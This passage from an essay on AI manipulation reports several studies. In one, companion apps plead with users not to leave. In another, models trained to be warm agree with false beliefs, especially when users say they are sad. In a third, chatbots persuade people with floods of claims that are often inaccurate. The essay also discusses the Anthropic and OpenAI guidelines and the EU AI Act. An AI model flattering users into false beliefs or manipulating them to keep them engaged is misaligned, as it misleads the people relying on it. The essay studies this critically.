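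The promise of one more thing also caused less resentment than the plea. Another 1,137 people read these exchanges, imagining themselves as the user, and rated all five tactics as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. Their stated likelihood that they would stop using the app was 70 on a 100-point scale after the plea, compared with 46 after the neutral goodbye and 43 after the promise. A company that dropped any tactic that drove customers away would therefore drop the plea but keep the promise, which was the most effective tactic.

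One could adapt the changed-risk test to these apps by varying the user's reason for leaving. If a companion app pleads as hard with a user whose child is crying as with one who is bored, its pleading doesn't depend on whether the user has good reason to stay.

### Warmth and accuracy

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether making a chatbot warmer changes what it tells people. They took 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations with chatbots and rewrote each chatbot reply to be warmer, while trying to keep its content the same. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, then asked the models questions with known answers about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

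The warmer models gave wrong answers more often, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when users said they were sad, and it was 11 points when they suggested a wrong answer. In one of the researchers' examples, a user who feels down says they think the earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees.

The training had not simply damaged the models, since most of them did as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of them on cold, concise versions of the same replies, accuracy stayed about the same or improved. The 2025 version of their study also reports similar but smaller and less consistent losses of accuracy in two models that were instructed to be warm but not retrained, with errors rising by up to 14 points when users stated false beliefs.

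These models date from 2024 or earlier, and developers may since have learned to make a model warm without making it less accurate. Still, the experiment shows why it is hard to judge tone separately from reasons. Sad users received more false information because the training rewarded warmth, and in human writing warmth may often go along with not contradicting people. This was not manipulation under Noggle's original account, because nobody was trying to give users false beliefs, but it might be under the Mistake Account if the warmth led users to accept the false answers.

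The result is also relevant to CLINIC. An adviser who wants to comfort a patient can tell her that one person in twenty recovered and say no more. A chatbot trained to be comforting might agree when she says she is sure to recover, and her hope would then rest on a false belief.

### Emotion and information in AI persuasion

The evidence so far suggests that chatbots persuade more through information than through emotional appeals, although people often worry about the latter. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models' messages seemed less persuasive when the models were told to use emotion than when they were told to use logic. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) cites work by Timm and colleagues in which models appealed to logic more often than people did, while people relied more on expressions of support and trust.

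The largest experiments had similar results. Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. They gave the models one of eight instructions. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people's opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and models told to focus on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Telling stories was less effective than giving facts. Appealing to the listener's moral values, or drawing out the listener's experiences as some political canvassers do, was less effective than the instruction only to be persuasive. Adapting the message to what the chatbot knew about the person added less than half a point on average.

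In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, some of the same researchers (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with elite debaters. The debaters moved people's opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated to politics did, and AI moved them 4.6 points further. When the AI had to write at human speed and length, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the AI did no better than coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of claims very closely predicted persuasiveness. People who said they had relied on stories, values or careful listening were no more persuasive than those who had relied on facts.

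If a false claim persuades people as well as a true one, then factual claims can work as levers too, even though someone who gives facts seems to be offering reasons. The chatbots' facts were often wrong. In the 2025 experiments, one version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under the other instructions. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion, and people could hardly tell when a chatbot was making things up.

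Even true claims can have this effect if there are too many of them, which is Noggle's point about flooding a listener with irrelevant details. Someone who reads 37 claims in a quarter of an hour has little time to ask which are relevant. Hackenburg and colleagues can't say whether people weighed each claim or just took the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, perhaps because they had forgotten good reasons or had never really accepted them.

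Emotion is also difficult to separate from information. In another of the 2026 experiments, an AI and professional fundraisers asked people to give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The researchers told the AI to explain what donations achieve. It raised 14.7 pence more per person than the fundraisers did, and people also rated it higher for arousing emotion. They may have rated it higher on everything because it had convinced them, or the facts may have moved them, as the description does in FAMINE.

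These experiments suggest that a rule aimed only at emotional language would miss much of what makes chatbots persuasive. But they concern opinions and donations, so they do not show that emotion has little influence in other settings. A companion app, for example, can keep users talking without convincing them of anything.

### What companies and the law say about emotional appeals

Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution. In the version it published in January 2026, the company allows Claude to appeal to people's emotions or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. This rule is close to Noggle's two ideals for emotions. The rule would allow FAMINE but rule out LAYOFF, where the anxiety is irrelevant to the decision. The word "accurate" also suggests an objective standard, not just Claude's own view of what is right.

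Other parts of the constitution resemble other accounts of manipulation. Anthropic tells Claude not to exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's rational agency, which matches the language of the bypassing account. Anthropic also treats it as a warning sign if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, which recalls the hidden influence account. And it wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend who cares about us is. A companion chatbot that pleads with people not to log off would fail that standard even if everything it said were true.

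OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, puts more emphasis on aims. It forbids the assistant to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own, including by psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts or selective emphasis. The concern with why the assistant influences people is similar to Klenk's, while concealment and selective emphasis are typical of trickery. But the clinic's chatbot would be pursuing the clinic's agenda, not its own, so OpenAI needs other rules for it. The Model Spec also lets the assistant empathise with a user's reasons for holding a view, but not change its own position just to agree with the user, a distinction the warm models failed to observe.

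These documents affect users only as far as training makes the models follow them. The warmth experiment shows that training a model to do one thing can unintentionally change something else.

The European Union's AI Act is narrower. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", to distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The prohibition applies only if this leads them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to cause it. The reference to subliminal techniques and impaired decisions resembles the bypassing account. The harm requirement is more like Barnhill's self-interest condition, though the Act also counts harm to other people.

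The Article covers systems that have the effect of distorting behaviour as well as those that have it as their objective, so the word "purposefully" need not bring back the problem of intention. In its 2025 guidelines on the prohibited practices, the European Commission recognises that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from people's ratings of its replies, even if its provider did not intend it to. This is close to Klenk's functional reading. The Commission also accepts that lawful persuasion can appeal to emotion, provided it is open and respects people's autonomy.

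Another part of Article 5 prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. That list does not include sadness or loneliness, although the warm models gave the most extra wrong answers to sad users.

Because of its harm requirement, the law treats similar techniques very differently. A companion chatbot that keeps someone talking for another minute and a half has probably not caused significant harm, though the Act recognises that harm can build up over time. A chatbot that failed the changed-risk test while recommending a dangerous operation instead of a scan could frighten people into risking their lives to avoid a one-in-a-thousand danger. Anthropic's rule would count against either chatbot if what it told people was inaccurate, but Article 5 is much more likely to apply to the one recommending the operation.
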